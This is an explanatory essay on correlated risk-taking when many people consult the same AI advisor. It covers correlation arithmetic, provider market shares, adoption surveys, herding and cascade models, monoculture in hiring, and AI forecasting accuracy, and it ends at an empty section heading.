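# Correlated risk-taking when many decision makers consult the same AI advisor

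## What it means to share an advisor, and why correlation matters

An AI advisor is a general-purpose AI model, or a product built on one, that people ask for advice on decisions they make themselves. Company managers, investors and officials now ask such advisors how much risk to take and where to take it, and a handful of companies supply nearly all of the underlying models. Computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many separate decision makers rely on the same algorithm or model. It resembles herding, an older subject in economics, in which people set aside their own information to do what others do. But herding requires people to watch each other, while clients of one AI advisor can make the same choice without knowing that the other clients exist.

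Suppose a thousand founders each have two years of savings and more than one business idea. One could work on a new battery chemistry or on booking software for dentists; another could open a clinic or write similar software for vets. Thirty years ago they would have asked former bosses, relatives and a local bank manager. Much of that advice would have been poor, but the mistakes would have varied. If all thousand instead ask the same chatbot which idea to pursue and how much of their savings to put in, any tendency it has to rate software above hardware will appear in all thousand conversations. Fund managers are in a similar position if they all ask one model in the same bad week whether to hold fewer shares, but they have less time to find out that they share an advisor.

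The worry about shared AI advice is a chain of five claims:

1. The advisors are few.
2. They share an attitude to risk.
3. People follow their advice.
4. Decisions that used to differ therefore converge.
5. Convergence has a cost: an economy loses some of the odd ventures from which new industries come, and its markets become more likely to fail all at once.

The argument that a shared advisor creates collective risk fails if any of its steps fails. People may ask for advice and then do what they already meant to do. One model may give a thousand people different answers because they told it different things. Decisions may also converge on something better than what people would have chosen alone, so anyone who claims that convergence is harmful has to show that the group loses more from sameness than its members gain from good advice.

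### Beliefs, appetite and the bet itself

"The same advice" can mean that people share beliefs about the odds, share a risk appetite, or choose the same particular bet, and these have different consequences.

People who share an advisor can end up sharing its mistaken beliefs. Suppose the battery venture costs 1 and pays 20 if it works, and its true chance of working is 10%. Its expected payoff is 2, twice the cost. If an advisor puts the chance at 4%, the expected payoff looks like 0.8, and the venture seems to lose money on average. When a thousand founders misjudge such odds separately, some too high and some too low, many of the errors cancel and a fair number of battery companies still start. If they all take the 4% from one model, they make the same error and it doesn't cancel. A good forecaster reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Even when forecasts are calibrated, so that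 events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, everyone who relied on the same forecast is wrong together in the other 30% of cases.

Risk appetite is how much uncertainty a decision maker accepts for a given expected gain, as distinct from what they believe the odds are. Suppose the advisor tells every founder to stake no more than a fifth of their savings. A thousand founders with identical caution can still stake that fifth on a thousand unrelated ventures, and the failure of the dental software has no bearing on the battery. Equal appetite alone leaves the outcomes independent. (A very low shared appetite could still thin out the long shots, which is a loss of a different kind: fewer unusual bets, but no greater tendency for the remaining ones to fail together.)

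When people choose the same bet, their outcomes become correlated, however much risk each is willing to take. A bold founder and a timid one who both write booking software for vets face the same customers and competitors, so a bad year in that market is likely to hurt both.

Less obviously, people with quite different investments can also lose money together if they all change their appetite for risk at the same moment. If a frightening headline leads a thousand investors to ask the advisor whether they should hold less risk, and it tells each of them yes, they all sell at once. Prices then fall broadly, including those of assets that had little in common the day before.

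These routes had different effects in a simulation in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026). In its artificial market of 20 shares, software forms views on each client's behalf, moves money between shares and runs an automatic risk check every day. When Kohli had the software act more strongly on its views, extreme five-day distortions in the price of single shares grew from 390 to 485 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), but extreme five-day falls in the whole market hardly changed, going from 195 to 186 basis points. A view that one share will beat another mostly moves money between the two, so shared views crowd people into the same shares without much net selling. Market-wide selling came from risk rules that cut everyone's exposure together. Because the software trades by fixed rules with no person in between, the result applies to advisors only to the extent that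 people act on the advice quickly and in step.

### What correlation does to an average

Correlation measures how much two outcomes move together, on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. A short calculation gives its effect on a group.

Let N firms each make a decision whose result has a standard deviation of s, the usual measure of how widely results spread around their mean. Let r be the average correlation between pairs of firms. The variance of the average result (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

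Var(average) = [N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] / N² = (1 − r)s²/N + r s²

The term (1 − r)s²/N is idiosyncratic risk, which affects individual firms separately and averages out towards zero as the number of firms, N, grows. The term r s² is common risk, which affects every firm at once. Adding firms doesn't reduce common risk, because the term doesn't depend on N.

A group of fully independent firms would have a variance of s²/N. Setting that equal to the expression above gives the effective number of independent decision makers, which is how many independent firms would show as much joint variation as the actual, correlated group:

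Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Suppose the returns of 100 firms each have a standard deviation of s = 10 percentage points. If the returns are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the correlation between any two firms is r = 0.3, the variance of the average is 0.7 + 30 = 30.7, and its standard deviation is about 5.5 points. The average then varies as much as the average of about 3.3 independent firms.

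| Average correlation r | Standard deviation of the average, 100 firms | Effective number, 100 firms | Effective number, 10,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of firms cannot exceed 1/r, however many firms there are. Most of the loss occurs at low correlations. A correlation of 0.05, which few people would notice in a scatter plot, cuts the effective number for a hundred firms by more than four fifths.

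Real firms never start from zero correlation, because they pay the same interest rates, buy the same fuel and read the same business press. If r is already 0.2 before they consult an AI advisor, a rise to 0.3 reduces the effective number from 4.8 to 3.3 and raises the standard deviation of the average from 4.6 to 5.5. That increase in common risk is real but modest compared with the fall from 100 to 3.3 when r starts at zero, and it is a fairer estimate of what an AI advisor could add.

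Correlation also rises in turbulent periods. Kohli's simulation is based on the daily returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. The average correlation between pairs was 0.18 in calm periods and 0.48 in the most turbulent tenth. By the formula, the 20 companies were equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones in calm periods and about 2 in turbulent ones. An r estimated from an ordinary year will therefore understate how alike outcomes are in a crisis.

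Each firm's own risk, s, is 10 in every row of the table. A founder who cares only about their own company therefore has no reason to mind a higher r or to pay for different advice. A higher r matters to those exposed to the whole group, such as a bank that lends to all hundred firms, a pension fund that owns them, or a government that taxes them. For them, it means systemic risk, the risk that many failures at once stop a market or an economy from working. However, the formula does not account for the mean. If the shared advice raises every firm's expected return, the group may be better off even with a wider spread.

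### How few the advisors are

Kohli extends the formula to a market with several AI providers. Each client's view has a personal part, which comes from the client's own circumstances, and a part that comes from the model. Different models also agree with each other to some extent. The average correlation between clients is then

r = (1 − h)[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]

where h is the personal share of the variation in views, ρ is the correlation between models from different providers, and H is the chance that two clients picked at random use the same provider. H is the sum of the squared market shares, a standard index of concentration. Kohli sets ρ at 0.48, from experiments with AI traders, and h at 0.4. For H, Kohli uses usage shares from September 2026 by the web analytics company StatCounter, in which one provider has 80.5%, and obtains 0.66. The result is an effective number of about 2.0, however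 many millions of clients there are.

Kohli describes the 80.5%, probably the most quoted figure on the subject, as usage. But according to Statcounter's press release on the April figures, *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026), it counts referrals, which are visits to a website from people who clicked a link inside a chatbot. A founder who asks whether to quit a job, reads the answer and clicks on nothing is not counted. The figure also omits Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, because Grok does not identify itself to the sites it sends people to. On this measure ChatGPT had 84.2% in April 2025 and 76.9% a year later, before recovering to about 80%.

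The market looks less lopsided when measured by visits to the chatbots themselves. The traffic analyst Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received 56.6% of visits to seven assistants in October 2026, Google's Gemini 24.7% and Anthropic's Claude 11.7%, according to *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a summary by the marketing agency Momentic. These figures omit phone apps, the assistant inside Meta's apps, and large Chinese services such as Doubao. ChatGPT's lead is weaker still among phone apps, where the analytics firm Apptopia put its share at 45.3% in January 2026, down from 69.1% a year before, according to Fortune (2026).

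Similarweb's shares, which give OpenAI about half of the market instead of four fifths, lower H from 0.66 to about 0.40. In Kohli's formula, that raises the effective number only from 2.0 to 2.4. Even an unlimited number of equally small providers would raise it only to 3.5, because the models agree with each other. The assumption about h, which is how much a model's answer depends on who is asking, matters far more, and Kohli cites no measurement for it. The effective number is 1.5 when h is 0.2 and about 12 when h is 0.9, the two ends of the range that Kohli tries in other runs.

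Market-share figures that count products understate concentration because, as Kohli points out, several consumer products run on the same underlying models. Figures that count providers can overstate it, since customers of one provider may use different models. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, found that 46% of OpenAI's large business customers had its then recent GPT 5.2 in production, while many kept using earlier models because those worked well enough.

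No single provider dominates among businesses in the same way, and two surveys by investment firms each found that the leader was a company the firm had invested in. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), published by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 495 US decision makers. It estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% for the three. A few weeks later, Wang and colleagues at a16z, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed executives at 100 large companies and estimated OpenAI's share at about 56%. Both firms disclose their stakes. Their surveys also covered different populations, as a16z left out the AI coding start-ups that buy heavily from Anthropic.

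Both figures are weak evidence about advice, because most of the spending is on coding. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending in October that Ramp, a corporate card company, could assign to a department. The use of general-purpose chatbots is a better guide to which model a finance director asks about a risky acquisition, and Wang and colleagues found OpenAI ahead there.

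Firms also use more than one AI provider. In the a16z survey, 81% of companies were using or testing three or more model families. In Ramp's October figures, 44.8% of its business customers pay Anthropic and 40.6% pay OpenAI, but only 56.8% pay for any AI, so at least 28.6% must pay both. A firm with two subscriptions does not necessarily put the same question to both models, so this overlap may protect less against monoculture than it appears to. An earlier note by Kharazian, *Anthropic's breakout month*, describes engineers who prefer one model and a sales team that uses another, an arrangement in which each decision still gets only one model's opinion.

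### How many people ask them

Published figures for AI use among private investors range from 19% to 78%, and much of that range comes from differences in what the surveys asked. eToro's *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025) reports that 19% of 11,000 investors in 13 countries use AI tools to pick or alter investments, up from 13% a year earlier, which is close to a measure of acting on advice. In Britain, a Fidelity International survey described in Professional Paraplanner's *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions* (2026) found that 23% of investors use AI to help inform investment decisions, with use falling from 36% of those under 35 to 5% of those over 55. EY's *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026) reports that 49% of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries had used AI in any way to support savings or investment decisions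 in the previous six months.

The higher figures cover looser kinds of use. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Nearly Two-Thirds Of Retail Investors Now Use AI To Inform Investment Decisions* (2026), a press release from the financial website Investing.com, reports that 62% of 938 US investors have used AI to assist with investment decisions. Crowdfund Insider's *Survey Indicates Majority of Retail Investors Using AI to Guide Decisions* (2026) breaks this down into 24% who use it regularly, 27% who use it occasionally, and 11% who had tried it once or twice. Kohli adds that, in the same survey, 22% used AI to assist with portfolio decisions and 24% named market herding as a concern. The 78% comes from BridgeWise's survey of 2,100 people in 19 countries, reported in InvestmentNews' *AI adoption in investing hits inflection point* (2026). All five organisations sell something to investors or to the firms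 that serve them, and the two highest figures come from sellers of AI investment tools.

Professional investors report heavier use. In a survey for the Center for Audit Quality, an association of audit firms, 68% reported moderate or extensive use of AI in research and decision-making, though only 26% called their use extensive. The law firm Cooley summarizes the survey in *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions*.

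Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares three estimates of AI use by businesses. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said that their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function; more than a third of them work at companies with over $1 billion in revenue. In September 2026, 55.9% of Ramp's US customers paid for an AI product. The US Census Bureau, which has no commercial interest in the result and samples firms of every size, found that 19.8% had used AI in a business function in the two weeks before its spring survey. These populations are easy to confuse. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, says that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September. That figure appears to come from Ramp's series, and so describes Ramp's customers.

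None of the business estimates separates asking for advice from drafting emails or writing software, but they do suggest that people are still in charge. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, shows that business use of AI drops sharply at weekends, as card spending does. This evidence is indirect, because software that employees start on a Monday morning would leave the same pattern. Tully and colleagues looked at how companies had built their systems and counted only 16% of large-company deployments as true agents, able to plan and act by themselves, though that was in late 2025.

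Comparable surveys of founders are hard to find. The closest evidence is from Kharazian, who found that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these businesses are largely venture-backed. Young companies are therefore the heaviest buyers of AI, but we can't tell from card payments whether their founders ask it what to build.

The spread in these surveys matters because the average correlation grows with the square of adoption. Suppose a share f of decision makers follow an AI advisor, any two followers correlate at 0.49 (the value behind Kohli's effective number of 2.0), and everyone else is independent. The probability that a random pair are both followers is f², so the average correlation across the population is 0.49f². With eToro's 19%, it is about 0.018, and a very large population behaves like about 56 independent decision makers. With Investing.com's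 62%, it is about 0.19, and the same population behaves like five. The lower adoption figure is probably nearer the truth for now, because people who tried a chatbot once or twice are not followers.

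## When better advice for each person leaves the group worse off

Economists and computer scientists have built models in which a shared advisor improves each person's choice but makes the choices more alike, and the group can end up worse off. They disagree about how much worse. Most of these models predate AI advisors or deal with hiring, so their implications for advice about risk depend on which of their assumptions still hold.

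### One advisor against 101 opinions

Suppose 101 people judge whether a venture is worth backing, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Their majority is wrong only about 13 times in a million. By the Condorcet jury theorem, if independent people are all equally likely to be right, and more likely right than wrong, the chance that their majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If all 101 people instead follow an advisor that is right 80% of the time, each makes a third fewer mistakes. But the majority is now wrong 20% of the time, because every vote repeats the advisor's opinion.

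Much of this damage occurs before everyone has adopted the advisor. If 30 of the 101 people follow it and the rest rely on their own judgement, the majority is wrong about 11.5% of the time, because whenever the advisor is wrong, at least 51 of the other 71 people have to be right to outvote its followers. With 20 followers, the figure is about 1.4%.

The group's verdict matters only if somebody uses it, such as when a committee votes, a market price combines the opinions of many traders, or later people learn from what earlier ones did. If each of the 101 people acts alone and nobody combines their answers, the expected number of mistakes falls from about 30 to about 20, and the only drawback is that the mistakes all happen at once.

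The example also overstates the accuracy of the 101 people by assuming that their errors are independent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that people make many of the same mistakes. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.2, the 101 people are equivalent to about five independent people, and a majority of five is right roughly 84% of the time, only slightly more often than the advisor.

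### Information cascades

Even without an advisor, people who watch each other before deciding lose much of their independence. In an information cascade, each person rationally copies earlier decisions, so their choices reveal no new information. Banerjee (1992), in *A simple model of herd behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, developed the idea independently.

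In the basic model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that costs 1/2 and is worth either 0 or 1, with equal chances. Each has a private signal that is right with probability p. Each also sees what the earlier people did, but not what signals they had. With p = 0.7, the decisions go as follows:

1. The first person follows their own signal.
2. The second person can infer the first one's signal from the choice. If their own signal agrees, they do the same. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and they toss a coin.
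3. If the first two both adopted, the third adopts even with an unfavourable signal, because the two earlier choices outweigh it. Everyone later reasons in the same way, and a cascade has begun. If the first two chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

After two people, the chance of a correct cascade is 59.5%, the chance of a wrong one is 19.5%, and in the other 21% of cases none has started. After ten people, the chance that none has started is 0.04%. In the long run the group settles on the right choice with probability

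p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

which is 75.3% when p = 0.7. The cascade is wrong the other 24.7% of the time. A thousand people whose pooled signals would almost never mislead them thus end up only about five points more accurate than one person deciding alone.

An advisor that is right 80% of the time would improve on that cascade. Whether shared advice makes the group's verdict worse therefore depends on how people would have decided without it. Their majority would have been right almost every time only if they had decided independently.

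Bikhchandani and colleagues also found that a slightly better-informed leader can make followers worse off. If the first person's signal is a little more accurate than everyone else's, the second person copies the first person's choice regardless of their own signal, and so does everyone after. Suppose everyone else's signals are right 70% of the time. If the first person's signal is right 71% of the time, everyone ends up right 71% of the time. If it is right 69% of the time, the second person uses their own signal, which gives later people more information, and in the model they end up right about 80% of the time. An AI advisor that everyone consults before deciding is like that first person, so a small advantage over its clients may be worse for them than a small disadvantage.

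Cascades break easily because they rest on what a few early people knew. In a numerical example with p = 0.75, Bikhchandani and colleagues found that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time if no new public information arrives. An average of one public release per thousand people raises this to 86%, and ten releases raise it to 98%. An advisor could have the same effect if it brings in new evidence, but not if it mostly repeats what others have already chosen. People so overconfident that they ignore the crowd could also have this effect.

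Fine-grained choices also weaken cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by In Ho Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right action when people can choose from a continuous range, since small differences in their actions reveal what they know. This applies to deciding how much to invest, if others can see the amounts, but not to deciding whether to quit a job. Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* reviews models in which cascades arise in markets even though prices reflect what traders know.

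### Being wrong in company

A manager may copy others to protect a career, even when the others' choices contain no useful information. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models two managers who decide in turn whether to invest. Able managers receive informative signals and the others receive noise, but managers don't know which kind they are. Employers judge each manager by their choice and its outcome.

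Scharfstein and Stein assume that able managers tend to make the same mistakes. If the second manager contradicts the first, the market therefore judges them less likely to be able. So if the first manager invests, the second does too, even with an unfavourable signal. If the project fails, both look unlucky, whereas a manager who fails alone looks incompetent. Following the first manager is rational for the second but inefficient for society.

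Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the assumption about shared mistakes is unnecessary except in a special case. Managers want to look as if they received the signal that later events will confirm. Once the first manager invests, success looks more likely, so the second protects their reputation by acting as if their own signal was favourable too. This holds even if the two managers' signals are independent.

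Neither paper is about AI, but a model's recommendation could take the place of the first manager's choice. A finance director who rejects an acquisition that the AI recommended, and then sees a rival profit from it, has made a conspicuous personal mistake. If the director follows the advice and the deal fails, he or she can tell the board that the AI recommended it and would have given competitors the same advice. The wish to avoid blame would influence even directors who think the AI is wrong, so surveys of how much people trust AI advice would not detect it.

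Traders can gain directly from knowing what others know. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein show in *Herd on the Street* that speculators who have to sell soon may all study the same information, because their profit depends on what other traders will do. These speculators may even choose information unrelated to the asset's value.

### The advisor as a public signal

A public signal is a piece of information that everyone receives and knows that others receive. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied what happens when such a signal becomes more accurate and people want to match each other as well as the truth. Let θ be the unknown right action, such as the level of investment that next year's demand will justify. Person i chooses an action aᵢ and receives the payoff

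uᵢ = −(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄)

Here Lᵢ is the average squared distance between person i's action and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ across the population. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching others. The Lᵢ − L̄ terms sum to zero, so one person's gain from matching is offset by other people's losses, and social welfare depends only on how close people's actions are to θ.

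Everyone sees a public signal y, and each person has a private signal xᵢ. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let α be the precision of the public signal and β that of each private one. A person's best action is (1 − r) times their estimate of θ plus r times the average action they expect from others. Morris and Shin solve this and find a single equilibrium:

aᵢ = [αy + (1 − r)βxᵢ] / [α + (1 − r)β]

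If r = 0, each signal counts in proportion to its precision. If r is positive, people give their private signals less weight than that, because the public signal also helps them to predict what others will do. The expected squared distance from θ is

[α + (1 − r)²β] / [α + (1 − r)β]²

Differentiating this with respect to α shows that a small improvement in the public signal makes people less accurate if and only if

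α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The table shows the effect for r = 3/4, with β set to 1.

| Public precision relative to private, α/β | Weight on the public signal that its precision justifies | Weight people give it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the harmful case is very unlikely. The right-hand side of the condition is at most 1/8, at r = 3/4, so improving the public signal can hurt only if private signals are more than eight times as precise. A typical private error would then be little more than a third the size of a typical public one. At r = 5/8 or 7/8, private signals have to be more than 10⅔ times as precise, and at r = 1/2 or below, improving the public signal never hurts. Introducing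 a public signal where there was none helps whenever α/β exceeds 2r − 1, so a public signal as precise as the private ones always helps.

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted these conclusions but added that the threshold for introducing a signal is high when r is close to 1. They also gave an example in which the public signal shares some errors with the private ones, and a more precise public signal can reduce welfare even outside Svensson's range. An AI advisor could well share errors with its clients in this way, since it learns from much of the same material they read.

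Svensson had central banks in mind, but the argument is just as strong for AI advice about the market as a whole, because few private investors have information eight times as precise as a good model's. A founder may be that much better informed about their own customers, but usually has less reason than a trader to match what others do, so r is probably low.

The argument is about the accuracy of individuals, and the accuracy of their average behaves differently. Morris and Shin also consider a planner who cares only about how close the average action is to θ. With n people, this planner would want each person to put a weight of nβ/(α + nβ) on their private signal. This weight is close to 1 in a large group because averaging cancels only the private errors.

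Suppose 100 people have no wish to match each other (r = 0) and consult an advisor exactly as precise as each person's own signal. They sensibly weight the two equally. Each person's expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.5, but the expected squared error of the group's average rises from 0.01 to about 0.25. The advisor would have to be 98 times as precise as one private signal for the average to be as accurate as it was without an advisor. The group's average can therefore get worse even if nobody follows the advisor blindly. Morris and Shin caution that the planner's formula relies on independent private errors, and that real private errors probably share some of their sources.

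Whether people put extra weight on public information depends on whether they want to match each other or differ. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, show that a motive to match others makes people more sensitive to public information and the economy as a whole more volatile. When people want to differ from each other, as competitors often do, Morris and Shin find that they put too much weight on their private information.

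### Two firms and one algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that a group can be worse off even when its members don't vote and don't want to match each other's choices. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but is the same for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list.

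For the firm that hires first, only the accuracy of its ranking matters. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it would often get its first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under several standard models of ranking errors, the first choice from an independent ranking is better on average than the second choice from the shared one, if the two rankings are equally accurate. Under those models, a committee with two posts to fill would do better on average to hire one person and then make a new ranking of the remaining candidates than to hire the top two from a single ranking.

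The algorithm therefore has to be somewhat more accurate than a firm's own judgement before the firm will use it against a rival that also uses it. At the threshold, the firm would do equally well by relying on its own judgement against that rival. It would do better if the rival also relied on its own judgement, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would thus gain if both gave up the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, but both are still worse off than if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down everyone's journey.

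The losses in their examples are small. In one, with two firms and three candidates, the total value of the people hired is about 4% lower than if both firms had used their own judgement. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. A much more accurate algorithm makes both firms better off. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a common model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. Under some other assumptions, a firm does better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate one of its own.

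The result is more serious when a bad choice can do more harm than good. Kleinberg and Raghavan construct cases in which the arrangement firms choose yields a negative total, even though the best arrangement would yield a positive one. They suggest that monoculture could also make investors overlook "budding entrepreneurs", but their model covers only hiring.

### How large the loss can be

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds the loss in a more general version of the hiring model. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the earlier paper.) The price of anarchy is the best achievable total value divided by the total value in the worst equilibrium when each firm chooses its advice selfishly. They prove that this ratio is at most 2 for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private advisors.

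The proof compares the people firms hire in the best arrangement with those they hire in the selfish one. In the selfish arrangement, some of the people a firm would have hired in the best arrangement have already gone to firms ahead of it in the queue. If these people account for at least half of the best total, the selfish arrangement already achieves half. Otherwise, more than half of the best total lies in people who are still available when their firm's turn comes. Each firm could switch to the advice it would have used in the best arrangement, and on average it would do at least as well as hiring those people. Since the selfish arrangement is an equilibrium, no firm gains by switching, so together the firms must already earn at least half of the best total.

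In the worst case, firms are hiring from a huge pool that contains one candidate worth 1, another worth almost 1, and many worth nothing. One shared advisor always puts the best candidate first and ranks the rest at random. Another puts both good candidates somewhere near the top. If all the firms use the first advisor, none gains by switching, but one firm hires the best candidate and the others almost certainly miss the other good one. With the second advisor, the firms together would have hired both.

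Kleinberg and colleagues describe the bound as reassuring, but half of the total value is still a large loss, although the losses in the 2021 paper's examples are far smaller. The bound requires that no candidate has a negative value and that, for any two candidates, the advisor is at least as likely to rank them correctly as to reverse them. If a reversal can be up to 1/(1 − δ) times as likely as the correct order, the bound becomes 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², which is 5 when δ is 0.5. If there is no limit on how advice can be biased, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

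Hedden and Raghavan also conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They examine three objections, again mainly about hiring:

- **Exclusion.** Critics fear that a person whom the shared algorithm dislikes will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is roughly fixed, so about the same number of people stay jobless under many algorithms as under one. If each firm instead hired everyone above a set score, varied algorithms would let more people in, but only because there would be more jobs.
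- **Agency.** A single algorithm may leave applicants fewer ways to improve their chances, or give them one large target to game. Hedden and Raghavan find that such arguments point in both directions.
- **Information.** Varied algorithms can collectively use more information than one, and they can discover good options that a single one would overlook. Hedden and Raghavan take this objection most seriously.

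They respond to the point about using information by suggesting that the algorithms be combined. They simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates whose true quality the firms could only estimate. A single algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate estimates chose the best candidates, independent algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary single algorithm did worst. They concede that building the combined algorithm may be impractical, since someone would first have to collect every evaluator's judgements.

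Discovery requires exploration, which means trying options whose worth is unknown, rather than exploitation, which means using options already known to be good. In Hedden and Raghavan's model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks the option with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people stop choosing it and never learn their mistake. In a monoculture, everyone sees the same record. Without one, separate groups keep separate records, so bad luck in one group does not affect the others. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period the monoculture is more likely to fail to identify the better option.

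They add that exploration can survive in a monoculture if people's preferences differ enough, or if some people ignore the advice. They also cite a result that a small fraction of risk-seeking people can explore enough for everyone, while risk-averse people contribute no exploration. If so, an advisor that talked those few risk-seekers out of taking risks could do more harm than its effect on the average client would suggest.

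### What carries over to advice about risk

The hiring models depend on two firms being unable to hire the same person, so firms with identical lists must choose different people. Hedden and Raghavan rely on this in their replies about exclusion and, in part, exploration. But investors can all buy the same stock, and any number of founders can write booking software for vets. The exploration theorem applies directly to these investors and founders because it assumes that anyone can choose any option.

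The number of ventures that get funded can depend on whether investors judge independently. Suppose ten investors would each back an unusual project with a probability of 10%. The project finds at least one backer 65% of the time if they judge independently, but only 10% of the time if they all rely on the same judgement.

Competition gives founders a reason to choose differently from their competitors. Hedden and Raghavan expect that drug companies with the same algorithm would still pursue different compounds, since only one company can patent each. But competition has this effect only if founders realise that their competitors are getting the same advice, and someone who asks a chatbot in private may mistake the answer for a personal insight.

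In the Morris and Shin model, people give a public signal extra weight because they know that others have seen it. Clients who don't know that they share an advisor have no reason to do this, so the overreaction disappears. The calculation with 100 people still applies, because it assumed only that everyone takes in the same error, not that people want to match one another.

All of these models also assume that one answer is right for everybody. That is reasonable for the odds that a battery company will succeed, but the share of savings a founder should put into it depends on the founder's risk appetite and circumstances. If an advisor gives everyone the same figure, some people will take more risk than suits them and others less, and none of the models include this harm. Its advice becomes less of a public signal if it adapts the figure to each client.

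The guarantee that selfish choices achieve at least half of the best total doesn't cover risky investments, because they can lose money. The models also mostly treat the advisor's errors as noise around the truth, too high as often as too low. If the advisor instead leans towards caution with every client, asking it again would not average away the error.

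## How cautious AI models are, and how alike

An advisor that knows the odds perfectly still needs a risk appetite before it can recommend anything. Take the battery venture again, which costs 1, pays 20 if it works and has a 10% chance of working, and suppose a founder can stake any share of their savings on it. Two advisors both know the 10% exactly. The first is risk-neutral, meaning that it ranks choices by expected money alone. Every unit staked returns 2 on average, so it recommends staking everything, although the founder then has a 90% chance of ending up with nothing. The second uses logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same and losing everything is infinitely bad. It recommends the share f that maximises

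0.1 ln(1 + 19f) + 0.9 ln(1 − f)

The maximum is at f = 1/19, or about 5% of savings. If the venture needs a stake above about 13%, the second advisor recommends staying out.

Both advisors are perfectly calibrated, and no one could distinguish them by their forecasts. An advisor could avoid the problem by giving only the odds and letting the client choose the amount, but people who ask how much to invest usually want a figure, and any figure implies a risk appetite.

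### How good the forecasts are

AI forecasts have improved quickly. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI programs compete with professional human forecasters. On a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best programs averaged −20, which means they gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at −0.26, or about a quarter of 1%, which is well within the range of chance.

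The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that the human scores date from 2024, a weakness the institute acknowledges. Dominus (2026) adds in *The Copier Line* that on questions taken from prediction markets, no entrant demonstrably beat the market price supplied with the question. An advisor that mostly passes on a market price gives its clients a public signal they could have looked up.

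These contests measure accuracy, which combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The models' calibration still seems to need correction, since most winning teams recalibrate the forecasts afterwards and cap the extreme ones, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. Someone who types a question into a chatbot gets the forecast without those corrections. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems. He also lists conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to the stock market if a certain party wins an election, as an unsolved problem. Most requests for advice call for conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if the client quits a job or buys a company.

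### Separating perceived risk from appetite

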